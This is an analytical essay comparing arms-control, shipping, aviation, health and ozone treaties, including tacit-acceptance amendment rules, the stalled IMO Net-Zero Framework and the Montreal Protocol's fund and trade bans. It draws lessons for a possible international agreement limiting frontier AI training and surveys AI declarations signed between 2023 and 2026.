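An AI model's weights are more like a bomb design than like plutonium. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors could compare its remaining material with its production records, but no similar comparison could show that a government had deleted every copy of a model. An agreement would have to stop dangerous weights from being created or stolen, or control the chips needed to run them at scale.

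Withdrawal would also need different treatment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long, and members would need to be able to leave in time to respond if an outsider started building one. But the North Korean case raises the worry that a member could prepare in secret and then leave quickly, so the remaining states would want a longer warning.

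Finke also argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and assumes that governments signing an AI agreement would take AI risk as seriously. If they didn't, an AI treaty could have the same clauses as the NPT but much weaker inspections.

The unequal status of nuclear and non-nuclear states may be the hardest part of the treaty to repeat. An AI treaty that named a few states as permitted developers would invite the complaint India made about the 1967 cutoff. A uniform cap on training would formally avoid this, but states that had already trained powerful models would keep them and the skills they had gained. Finke's main recommendation is a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. If each extension of the limit required a new decision, countries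 that were behind could demand access or other benefits each time. Non-nuclear states gave up this leverage in 1995. But developers might spend the final months preparing for the limit to lapse.

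## Rules that bind unless a state objects

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, but governments change the detailed rules for ships and aircraft almost every year. They can do this through tacit acceptance, under which a government's silence counts as agreement. Three United Nations agencies use versions of this procedure: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). An AI treaty might need something similar to keep its technical limits up to date.

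### Why shipping stopped waiting for ratifications

In early shipping conventions, an amendment took effect only after a large share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. IMO's *Conventions* explains that changing a convention therefore normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included all the amendments.

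Many of the governments that failed to accept those amendments probably did not oppose them. Formal acceptance requires work by ministries and sometimes parliaments, and a rule on lifeboats is rarely urgent. The 1974 convention therefore reversed the default for most technical rules, so that a government had to act to stop a change. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

### How the three procedures work

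| Rules | Who adopts a change | Usual or minimum wait | What stops it for everyone | What one state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO's annexes | Two-thirds of the Council | Three months, unless the Council sets longer | Disapproval by a majority of member states | File a difference |
| SOLAS, most technical rules | Two-thirds of the parties voting | At least 18 months | Objections from more than a third of parties, or from parties with at least half of world tonnage | Object, or exempt itself for up to a year |
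| MARPOL, annexes on ship pollution | Two-thirds of the parties voting | At least 16 months | Objections from at least a third of parties, or from parties with at least half of world tonnage | Decline the change, or require its own express approval first |
| WHO's health regulations | A majority of the members voting | 12 months for most states | Nothing, once members have adopted it | Reject it or enter a reservation |

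The Chicago Convention of 1944, reproduced by PacLII, lets the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a smaller body elected by the member states, adopt standards. Adoption takes 24 of the Council's 36 votes. Under Article 90, the Council then sends the standard to every member state, and it takes effect unless a majority (97 of 193) register disapproval, which has never happened.

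An individual state can opt out more easily. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule. The state must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within 60 days if the standard is an amendment, and ICAO tells all the other states. Nobody has to approve the difference. The main exception is the airspace over the high seas, where Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone.

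At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a committee adopts an amendment, and a period for objections follows. For SOLAS, the safety treaty, the period is two years unless the committee sets a different one of at least a year, according to the treaty text in acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951). MARPOL, the pollution treaty, allows as little as ten months. Under both treaties, the amendment takes effect six months after the objection period ends.

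The two treaties also set slightly different thresholds for blocking an amendment. SOLAS requires objections from "more than one-third" of the parties, while MARPOL requires them from "not less than one-third". With 99 parties, 33 objections would stop a MARPOL amendment but not a SOLAS one.

The tonnage test matters more than that one vote, because ship registration is concentrated in a few countries. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands make up a little under half of the world's merchant tonnage. With one or two other large registries, those three could stop an amendment that every other party accepted.

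MARPOL's Article 16, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), also lets the committee require express rather than tacit acceptance of a particular amendment, but it must decide this when it adopts the amendment. The amendment then takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, have expressly accepted it. A new annex always needs express acceptance.

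Article 21 of the WHO's constitution lets its members adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, such as quarantine and the names of diseases. Under Article 22, these bind every member except those that notify the organisation of a rejection or reservation in time. A regulation still takes effect for the other members no matter how many reject it.

The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, are stricter about partial opt-outs than about complete ones. If at least a third of the other parties object to a state's reservation and the state keeps it, the members can vote on whether it defeats the regulations' purpose. A state that rejects an amendment outright faces no such review.

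### What an objector gives up

A state's ships may have to follow a shipping rule even if the state has refused it. Under SOLAS, parties that have accepted an amendment need not honour an objector's safety certificates on matters the amendment covers. A government that uses the one-year exemption keeps the benefit of its certificates, so it has a reason to delay instead of objecting.

Under MARPOL, a state that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment. The Paris MoU, under which European states and Canada coordinate ship inspections, requires inspectors to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than ships from parties. A shipowner who wants to unload in Rotterdam therefore has to meet the amended rule wherever the ship is registered.

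Aviation has a similar mechanism. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Article 39 requires an aircraft that fell short of an airworthiness standard to carry a list of its failings, and Article 40 bars it from international service unless the states it enters give permission. An airline that wants to fly abroad therefore has a strong interest in its government meeting ICAO's standards.

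The WHO has no comparable penalty, since a government that rejects a health regulation loses no certificate or right of entry. Even states that have accepted the regulations can ignore them with little consequence. Many governments closed their borders in 2020 against the WHO's advice, and the organisation did not penalise them.

### How often states opt out

Nobody knows exactly how many aviation standards each state departs from. ICAO has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and it relies on governments to compare their own laws with them. Its safety audits have repeatedly found that many governments have no working system for doing so. A state that has filed no differences may comply fully or may never have checked. Governments that file many differences may be the more careful ones, so the number filed is a poor measure of compliance.

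Objections to shipping amendments are easier to count, because a state must file one to stay outside the rule. They seem uncommon for routine changes. According to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, IMO received no objections to a change to MARPOL's garbage rules that took effect in 2005. IMO also received none to a 2016 change on harmful packaged substances. These two technical amendments are too few to establish a rate.

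States sometimes use their right to object, including when they want a stricter rule. In 1992 the United States declared that MARPOL's new rules on tanker hulls would need its express approval. Its own law, passed after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, required double hulls, whereas the MARPOL rules also allowed other designs.

States have also rarely opted out of the health regulations. When members replaced the regulations in 2005, only India and the United States entered reservations. In 2022 members cut the time for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10. Four of the 196 parties (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) rejected that change and so kept the longer period.

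A larger dispute followed over the amendments that members adopted by consensus in June 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert, set up a committee to help countries carry out the regulations, and added commitments on funding and access to medical products. The WHO sent out notice of the amendments on 19 September 2024, which gave most governments until 19 July 2025 to reject them.

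The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio argued that they were vague and would give the WHO influence over American health policy. The WHO replied that it has no power to order lockdowns or other national measures. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but its departure would not take effect until January 2026, and silence in the meantime would have counted as acceptance. Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments.

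The new rules took effect on 19 September 2025 for the great majority of parties. The United States had opted out but could not delay them for anyone else, whereas it still delays the nuclear test ban treaty by not ratifying it. Cooperation against disease can continue when a country opts out because each country that reports outbreaks promptly helps the others. It is still weaker without the United States, which has some of the world's best laboratories and was the WHO's largest funder.

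### How the shipping Net-Zero Framework stalled

The Net-Zero Framework is a much harder test of tacit acceptance than a list of packaged chemicals. It would limit a ship's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, and ships over the limit would have to buy "remedial units". The proceeds would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

The IMO drafted its Net-Zero Framework as a new chapter of MARPOL's existing annex on air pollution (IMO, 2025). Under Article 16, a new annex would have needed express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, while a new chapter could take effect by tacit acceptance, unless enough parties objected. Several governments argued that a charge on ships' emissions went beyond MARPOL's purpose. According to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), the IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could include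 one. BIMCO is a shipping industry association that wants the IMO to keep using tacit acceptance.

In April 2025, IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The supporters had about 80 percent of the votes cast for or against, above the two-thirds needed for adoption. But about two dozen other countries abstained, and the United States did not attend. IMO planned to adopt the framework in October and expected it to take effect 16 months later, in 2027, according to its *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025).

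Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed at the October session that the framework should need express acceptance. Among 108 parties, roughly the annex's membership, opponents relying on numbers alone would need 36 objections to stop the framework under tacit acceptance. Under express acceptance, supporters would need 72 acceptances, so 37 governments could stop it by doing nothing. The proposal would have brought back this problem, which shipping governments had solved in 1974.

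Express acceptance might also have made some requirements apply retroactively. BIMCO points out that the draft contained fixed dates, beginning soon after the 16 months ended. Express acceptance could have taken much longer. The drafting group left both options in the text, according to the Liberian ship registry's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (LISCR, 2025).

The committee was due to vote on the acceptance rule first and then on the framework, Lloyd's List reported, but it held neither vote. On 17 October Saudi Arabia called for a vote on adjourning for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Riviera. Brazil argued that adjourning amounted to "saying no to the measures", because all the dates would have to change.

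Opponents needed fewer votes to delay the framework than supporters needed to adopt it. Of the 106 states voting for or against, adjournment needed a simple majority, or 54, while adoption would have needed two-thirds, or 71. India Shipping News reported that a clear majority supported adoption, but that majority could still have been well short of two-thirds. The 49 votes against adjournment do not measure support for the framework exactly, since some supporters may have preferred a delay to a defeat.

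Several large economies had changed sides since April. According to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework* by CIMAC, which represents the makers of large engines, China and India voted to postpone, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained after supporting the framework in April.

A week before the vote, three US cabinet members announced that Washington was considering action, including visa restrictions, against countries that supported the framework, Mcarthur (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*. Their statement also raised the possibility of port fees and sanctions on officials. *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, an analysis by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, traces a series of US warnings back to April.

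There is less evidence about what happened privately. The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the net-zero framework* mentions growing reports of bullying during the session. The mining billionaire Andrew Forrest complained of "intimidatory tactics" against delegates, according to MarineLink's *IMO Adjourns, Industry Responds* (2025), but his company invests in green fuels and had an interest in the result. The public threats are beyond dispute, but how many votes they changed is unknown, and countries such as China and India had their own economic reasons to want more time.

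The framework went a second year without a vote in 2026. Early that year, the United States asked IMO to "end consideration" of it, Sea and Job reported. Governments kept talking, but a working group in November ended without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke there still supported the main design, according to a university research group's account in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

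IMO had kept 4 December free to resume the adjourned session and vote on the framework. On 30 November it gave that day to the regular committee meeting instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). This ruled out a vote, since only the adjourned session could adopt the framework. The threats had continued. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that a senior American shipping official threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of states that supported the framework.

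The meeting produced a three-page outline for a new legal text, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The 2025 framework had two levels of emissions target, with a different charge for missing each. The outline starts with a single level and leaves the figures open. It would also let shipping companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. Tonga warned that the outline merely postponed the main disputes to the next session.

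Talks on the new text will resume in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He argued that forcing the matter at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

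A stronger reason for caution was that supporters may not have had two-thirds of the votes, and some of the large registries had joined the opposition. Even if the framework had been adopted, parties with half of world tonnage could have stopped it by objecting in writing. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay and warns that the search for consensus may make the agreement less ambitious.

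Tacit acceptance helps with governments that are indifferent or slow, because supporters don't have to collect their ratifications. It helps much less with governments willing to fight a rule. They know they will be bound after adoption unless they object, so they try to prevent adoption. The framework's opponents did this without having to file an objection under Article 16.

### What an AI body could borrow

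An AI treaty could put its technical details in annexes that a committee or council updates under tacit acceptance. The annexes might cover how to count the computing power used in training, which chips a company must register, and what a developer has to report. Most governments would have no strong view on changes to these details, and backlogs at a few ministries should not hold them up.

Lowering a cap on training would be more like the Net-Zero Framework. It would impose large costs on a few states and companies, which would probably contest the vote and perhaps the procedure. One remedy is to settle more of that dispute in the treaty itself, for example by letting the body lower the cap by no more than half in any year, based on a specified kind of evidence. Governments would then consent to that range when they ratified the treaty, and an outvoted state would know the most it could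 lose in one vote. Similarly, the ozone treaty lets a large enough majority tighten existing controls for every party.

The drafters would also have to decide how much opposition is enough to block an amendment. A test based on shares of computing power, modelled on the IMO's tonnage test, could give one country a veto over every amendment. A percentage threshold for entry into force could also give one country a veto, but only over whether the treaty takes effect. A test based only on the number of states would avoid giving any one country a veto, but the leading AI powers might then refuse to join.

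Speed is another difficulty. MARPOL's minimum is 16 months, while Finke put the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre at about four months. ICAO's three months would suit AI better, but a shorter period gives governments less time to study a change. Some would resist it, as four states did when they rejected the WHO's shorter deadline.

Published exemptions would work for some AI rules but ruin others. If a country files its safety reports in a different format, others can adapt more easily if they know about it. If a country with a frontier developer exempts itself from the training cap, its rivals will probably leave the treaty. The treaty could therefore allow exemptions from reporting rules but not from the cap, much as ICAO's members can depart from most standards but not from the rules of the air over the high seas. Temporary exemptions like those in SOLAS would help states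 that need time to pass a law. ICAO's experience also suggests that an AI body should audit compliance itself, because governments' own lists of their departures from the rules would be incomplete.

Member states could refuse to let a company sell AI services, or buy chips and data-centre capacity, unless its models met the standards. That could give companies a reason to follow the rules even if their own government had objected. One proposal would extend the approach used in aviation by certifying whole jurisdictions. Restricting market access would put the most pressure on companies that depend on foreign customers. It would do little about a government that trained a model for its own armed forces, or about an open-weight model already in circulation.

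Shipping rules are also easier to enforce than AI rules would be, because a cargo ship has to arrive in port, where an inspector can detain it. An AI developer can serve foreign users over the internet from a data centre that no member state can inspect, so members would have to police payments, business customers and chip supplies instead.

Countries with large markets can also use access to those markets to oppose a rule. The United States threatened supporters of the Net-Zero Framework with port fees and visa restrictions, the same kind of pressure that makes shipowners comply with IMO standards. If the United States opposed an AI standard, it could threaten to withhold chips or cloud services from states that voted for the standard, and few of those states could replace them.

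## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The governments that wrote the Montreal Protocol in 1987 threatened other states with lost trade to get them to join, whereas the United States used the same kind of threat to stop the shipping framework. The protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where the ozone protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams at the time. Forty-five states and the European Economic Community signed the original text. The protocol now has 198 parties, and the world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

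### Entry, trade and the grace period

The original text, in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set 1 January 1989 as the starting date, provided that at least eleven states or regional organisations accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption had ratified by then. Governments that together used more than a third of the chemicals could therefore have delayed the treaty by not ratifying. The United States and the European Community together used more than that, but both wanted the treaty to take effect, and about 30 governments had ratified by the deadline. India and China consumed too little in 1986 to delay it.

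Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. No party could join with reservations.

Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. They were then to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties too. A member's exports to non-parties were to count against its own consumption limit from 1993, but in 1990 the parties agreed to ban these exports instead. A non-party could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits. This exemption confined the penalty to states that avoided the limits, which is close to Barrett's advice to reserve trade penalties for free riders.

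A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay each limit by ten years, provided it stayed below that level. For China, with 1.1 billion people, this allowed 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four complied.

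### What India and China obtained in London

China's ministries disagreed about joining the protocol. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by Zhao and Ortolano, draws on interviews with officials to reconstruct the dispute. The chemical industry ministry feared that imported substitutes would close factories China had just built. The ministry responsible for refrigerators wanted to join because otherwise China could not export them to members. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid. At the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, Chinese delegates proposed an international fund, and India lobbied alongside them.

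Indian officials also objected that the countries that had caused the damage should repair it, and they feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes that India could not make. Two-thirds of the country's users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find or convert to substitutes.

Both countries attended the London meeting of June 1990 as non-parties. The amendment adopted there, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), created a Multilateral Fund to meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of switching away from the chemicals. The amendment also left developing countries some leverage after they joined. It stated that their capacity to comply would depend on the money and technology arriving. A country that could not comply because this support hadn't arrived could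 report the problem, and the parties would suspend proceedings against it until they had considered the matter.

The Indian and Chinese delegates then said they would recommend joining, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). One major contributor insisted that the fund should not become a precedent for other negotiations.

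The contributors tied part of the money to membership. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* provided $160 million over three years, and up to $80 million more when further countries joined. At a meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join and the fund was raised to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India joined in 1992.

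### Extortion or compensation

China behaved like a strategic holdout, basing its bargaining position partly on a threat. Pfluger quotes an official who accepted that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said that China would keep producing the chemicals anyway.

The stronger case is that the money was compensation. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88 percent of CFCs. The fund also paid for costs and was meant to leave no surplus. In the earlier ten-state example, the tenth state needed 8 to break even and received 18, whereas the fund's rules were designed to pay only the 8. Any developing member could apply, including Mexico, which had not held out and was the first country to ratify.

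India did not receive a windfall either. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, an Indian account, put the country's cost of compliance at about $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved about $24 million for India over four years. The estimate may be high, and more grants followed, but India had clearly not received the money in advance.

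The contributors could also hold back once they had what they wanted. Zhao and Ortolano report a shortfall of nearly $10 million in December 1994 and say some specialists believed rich countries slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. Chinese officials pushed for an early phase-out partly because they feared the money would stop. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it carried over from earlier budgets. Their expert panel had estimated that between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

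### Tightening an old limit and adding a new chemical

The parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through a decision called an adjustment. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, and it binds every party, normally six months after the formal notice goes out. A state that loses the vote can escape the new limits only by withdrawing from the treaty, and it would then face the trade bans.

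In 1987 the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the largest users. The London Amendment replaced this test with a requirement for separate majorities among the developing countries voting and among the other parties voting. Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 others vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes in favour, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from the others. If every developing country and 20 of the others supported it, it would have 80 percent of the votes and still fail. Either group can block a change, but no single state can, however large. The parties have agreed on every adjustment by consensus, so they have never needed to hold such a vote, but an objector knows that the others could.

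Adding a chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A clause in the 1987 text let a two-thirds vote make such additions effective, but the London Amendment deleted it.

| | London adjustment, 1990 | Kigali Amendment, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Developed countries had to end CFC consumption by 2000, instead of halving it from mid-1998 | The treaty gained limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that replaced CFCs and warm the climate |
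| When it took effect | 1991, without ratification | 2019, after 20 ratifications |
| Whom it binds | Every party | 175 of 198 parties by October 2026 |

The London meeting adopted its adjustment and its amendment on the same day. The adjustment took effect in 1991, but late ratifications delayed the amendment past its planned date to August 1992. The amendment covered the fund as well as carbon tetrachloride and other newly controlled chemicals.

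The parties negotiated for seven years before agreeing to limit HFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). China, India and Brazil blocked formal negotiations for part of that time, according to Dialogue Earth. They then obtained slower schedules than developed countries. India is in a group whose limits start in 2028, four years after those of other developing countries.

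A state that does not ratify an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment adds, so the trade bans on those chemicals apply to it. The trade ban on HFCs, however, does not begin until 2033.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Free riding kept the coalition small in Barrett's game. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked whether a trade penalty could sustain a larger coalition for climate policy. Each member of the proposed club would maintain a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would be much broader than the ozone treaty's trade bans, which cover only ozone-depleting chemicals and some products made with them.

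Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and assumed that each would join only if it gained by joining. He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, each with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 percent. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region, because cutting emissions cost many regions more than the tariff did.

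To see how the incentive works, suppose the other high-income countries have formed a club with a $25 carbon price and the United States is deciding whether to join.

| Annual effect on the United States | If it joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4 percent tariff | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | +$44.1 billion |

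Most of the advantage in the second row comes from the $36.7 billion the United States would gain by charging others the tariff. In the model, outsiders never retaliate. If retaliation wiped out that gain but cost the United States nothing more, joining would still leave it $7.4 billion a year better off than staying out. Retaliation that cost members much more would reverse the result. A large country outside the club could also recover some of its losses with its own tariffs. The American threats against supporters of the shipping framework suggest that a powerful outsider would not simply accept the penalty.

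Nordhaus acknowledges that a uniform tariff would also conflict with existing trade law. He proposes amending that law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but this would need the consent of some of the countries the tariff was meant to punish. Even narrower measures draw challenges. In 2025, Russia brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization against the European Union's charge on importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. No government has brought a case there against the ozone treaty's trade bans, perhaps because almost every state has accepted them.

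Nordhaus also left out side payments. He argued that a coalition free to divide its gains would keep breaking up as some members offered others a better split. The ozone treaty combined payments with trade penalties and has lasted, but its fund covers documented costs rather than dividing a surplus.

### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

The 1987 text included trade limits, but China and India stayed out. They moved toward joining only when the fund was created, and 17 countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Pfluger, and Zhao and Ortolano, therefore give money the largest role in these decisions. But the ban on imports from non-parties took effect in January 1990, only months before the London meeting, so the timing cannot separate the ban's effect from the fund's. China's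 refrigerator exporters cared about the ban, and the threat of lost trade helped overcome India's reluctance. The trade bans were probably a reason to join once the fund had made joining affordable.

The availability of substitutes mattered at least as much. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that later amendments restricted, is a useful comparison because it fell under the same treaty and institutions. Chinese farmers had no replacement they trusted, and in the early 2000s China had still not ratified those amendments, even though it had to ratify them to get full funding for alternatives. Its agriculture ministry and tobacco monopoly opposed ratification.

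A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, so governments had few firms to regulate, and those firms had a chance to sell the replacements. This helps explain why the producing countries acted first, but it explains less about India, where the difficulty was with thousands of small users.

Scientific evidence most clearly affected how strict the limits became. Researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which alarmed governments, but firm evidence that CFCs caused it came after the signing. By 1990 the World Meteorological Organization could tell delegates that the link was confirmed, and they replaced a 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. The science did less to persuade India, whose environmental researchers preferred to work on local pollution.

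The Kigali Amendment is evidence that trade penalties are not always necessary, since 175 parties have accepted it years before its trade ban begins. They already had a working fund, substitutes for many uses and three decades of experience working together.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI today? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Largely | A handful of companies train the most capable models, on chips from a few factories, though open-weight models spread the results |
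| Trade limits | For most states, but hardly for the United States and China | Most states depend on imported chips and cloud services, while the two leaders could retaliate |
| Money | For states that are behind | A fund could pay for safety work or access to AI services, but could hardly match what a leading developer expects to earn |
| Cheap substitutes | Only for some uses | A smaller or more specialised model can do many jobs, but not those for which developers want greater capability |
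| Clear science | No | Experts disagree about the size and timing of the danger, and have no measurement as plain as the ozone hole |

AI also differs from CFCs in how quickly a latecomer could do harm. Developing countries could have ten extra years to comply with the CFC limits because the damage was additive and built up slowly. A state with ten extra years to train powerful models could undo a cap completely. Grace periods, like exemptions, would therefore suit reporting duties but not the cap.

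Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves traces in the air. In November 2026 the parties discussed measurements showing that the amount of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere did not match reported emissions. Such measurements show that some reported figures are wrong even when every government's report looks complete. Inspectors have no equivalent measurement for AI training.

The adjustment rule might transfer better, since it gives poorer countries a collective veto without giving one to any single state. But a single state could still have a veto if one of the groups were small. An AI treaty could require a majority among states with frontier developers and another among the remaining states. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so either could veto any tighter limit.

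## Which governments signed AI agreements and which stayed out

The United States and China have each joined several AI agreements since 2023, but rarely the same ones, and none of the agreements they have both joined limits what either may build. By contrast, almost every state eventually joined the ozone treaty, including those that made and used most of the ozone-depleting chemicals.

Most of the agreements below are non-binding declarations. Only the Council of Europe convention and the agreement founding the Shanghai organisation are treaties. A government that dislikes a declaration can refuse to endorse it but cannot stop other governments from endorsing it, so its leverage depends on what the organisers will concede for its endorsement.

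| Date and instrument | How governments agreed | Who joined | Main absentees | Gap or concession in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Declaration | Endorsement | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | No specific commitments |
| May 2024, Seoul ministerial statement | Endorsement | 27 countries and the EU | China | Left thresholds for severe risk to be set later |
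| September 2024, Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty; each party ratifies | 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States | China | Each state chooses how to cover private companies |
| February 2025, Paris summit statement | Endorsement | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain | Little on severe risks |
| August 2025, UN scientific panel and dialogue | General Assembly resolution, without a vote | No member objected | None | Excludes military AI |
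| December 2025, Pax Silica Declaration | Signature | A handful of states at first; 24 members by June 2026 | China | No means of carrying it out |
| February 2026, appointment of the UN panel | General Assembly majority vote | 117 in favour | United States and Paraguay voted against | The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it |
| February 2026, New Delhi declaration | Endorsement | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Neither leading power | Voluntary measures only |
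| July 2026, World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty; each party ratifies | 29 states at first, 38 by November | United States | Creates an organisation, not a limit |
| September 2026, Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Endorsement | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China | Asks states only to "explore" a new institution |
| November 2026, Paris Declaration | Signature | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China | Leaves open whether to create a mechanism for sharing incident reports |
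| November 2026, San Francisco Declaration | Signature | Ten Pax Silica participants | China, and most of Pax Silica's own members | No immediate trade restrictions |

A gap in the last column is not always a concession, since a text may be weak because its authors wanted it that way.

### What organisers gave up for signatures

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, weakened its AI convention to accommodate the United States. Early drafts put the same duties on companies as on public authorities. The United States, which is not a member but took part in the talks, wanted the treaty to cover only governments, and several other states agreed. Under the final text, each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities but can choose other ways of dealing with risks from private companies. The text also exempts national security. The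 Biden administration signed in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified the treaty and so is not bound by it.

The United States and Britain, the two best-known governments that did not sign the statement at the Paris summit of February 2025, wanted opposite things. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. A stronger text might have won over Britain but would have given the United States more to object to.

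Britain has since signed the stronger Paris Declaration of November 2026, which covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This suggests its 2025 objection was sincere, though it changed prime minister between the two.

A year after the Paris summit, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation and did not call for either country to restrict anything. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The US government evidently did not regard endorsing the declaration as accepting such governance.

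### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, both without a vote. In August 2025 it agreed, also without a vote, to create a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue between governments. It limited both to non-military AI and told the panel not to prescribe policy.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 experts. It approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Two states abstained and 72 did not vote. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

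The United States could not block the appointments because they needed only a majority vote. The experts can publish assessments even if the US government objects to them. But the Assembly cannot bind its members to a limit on training, so the vote had very little effect on the United States.

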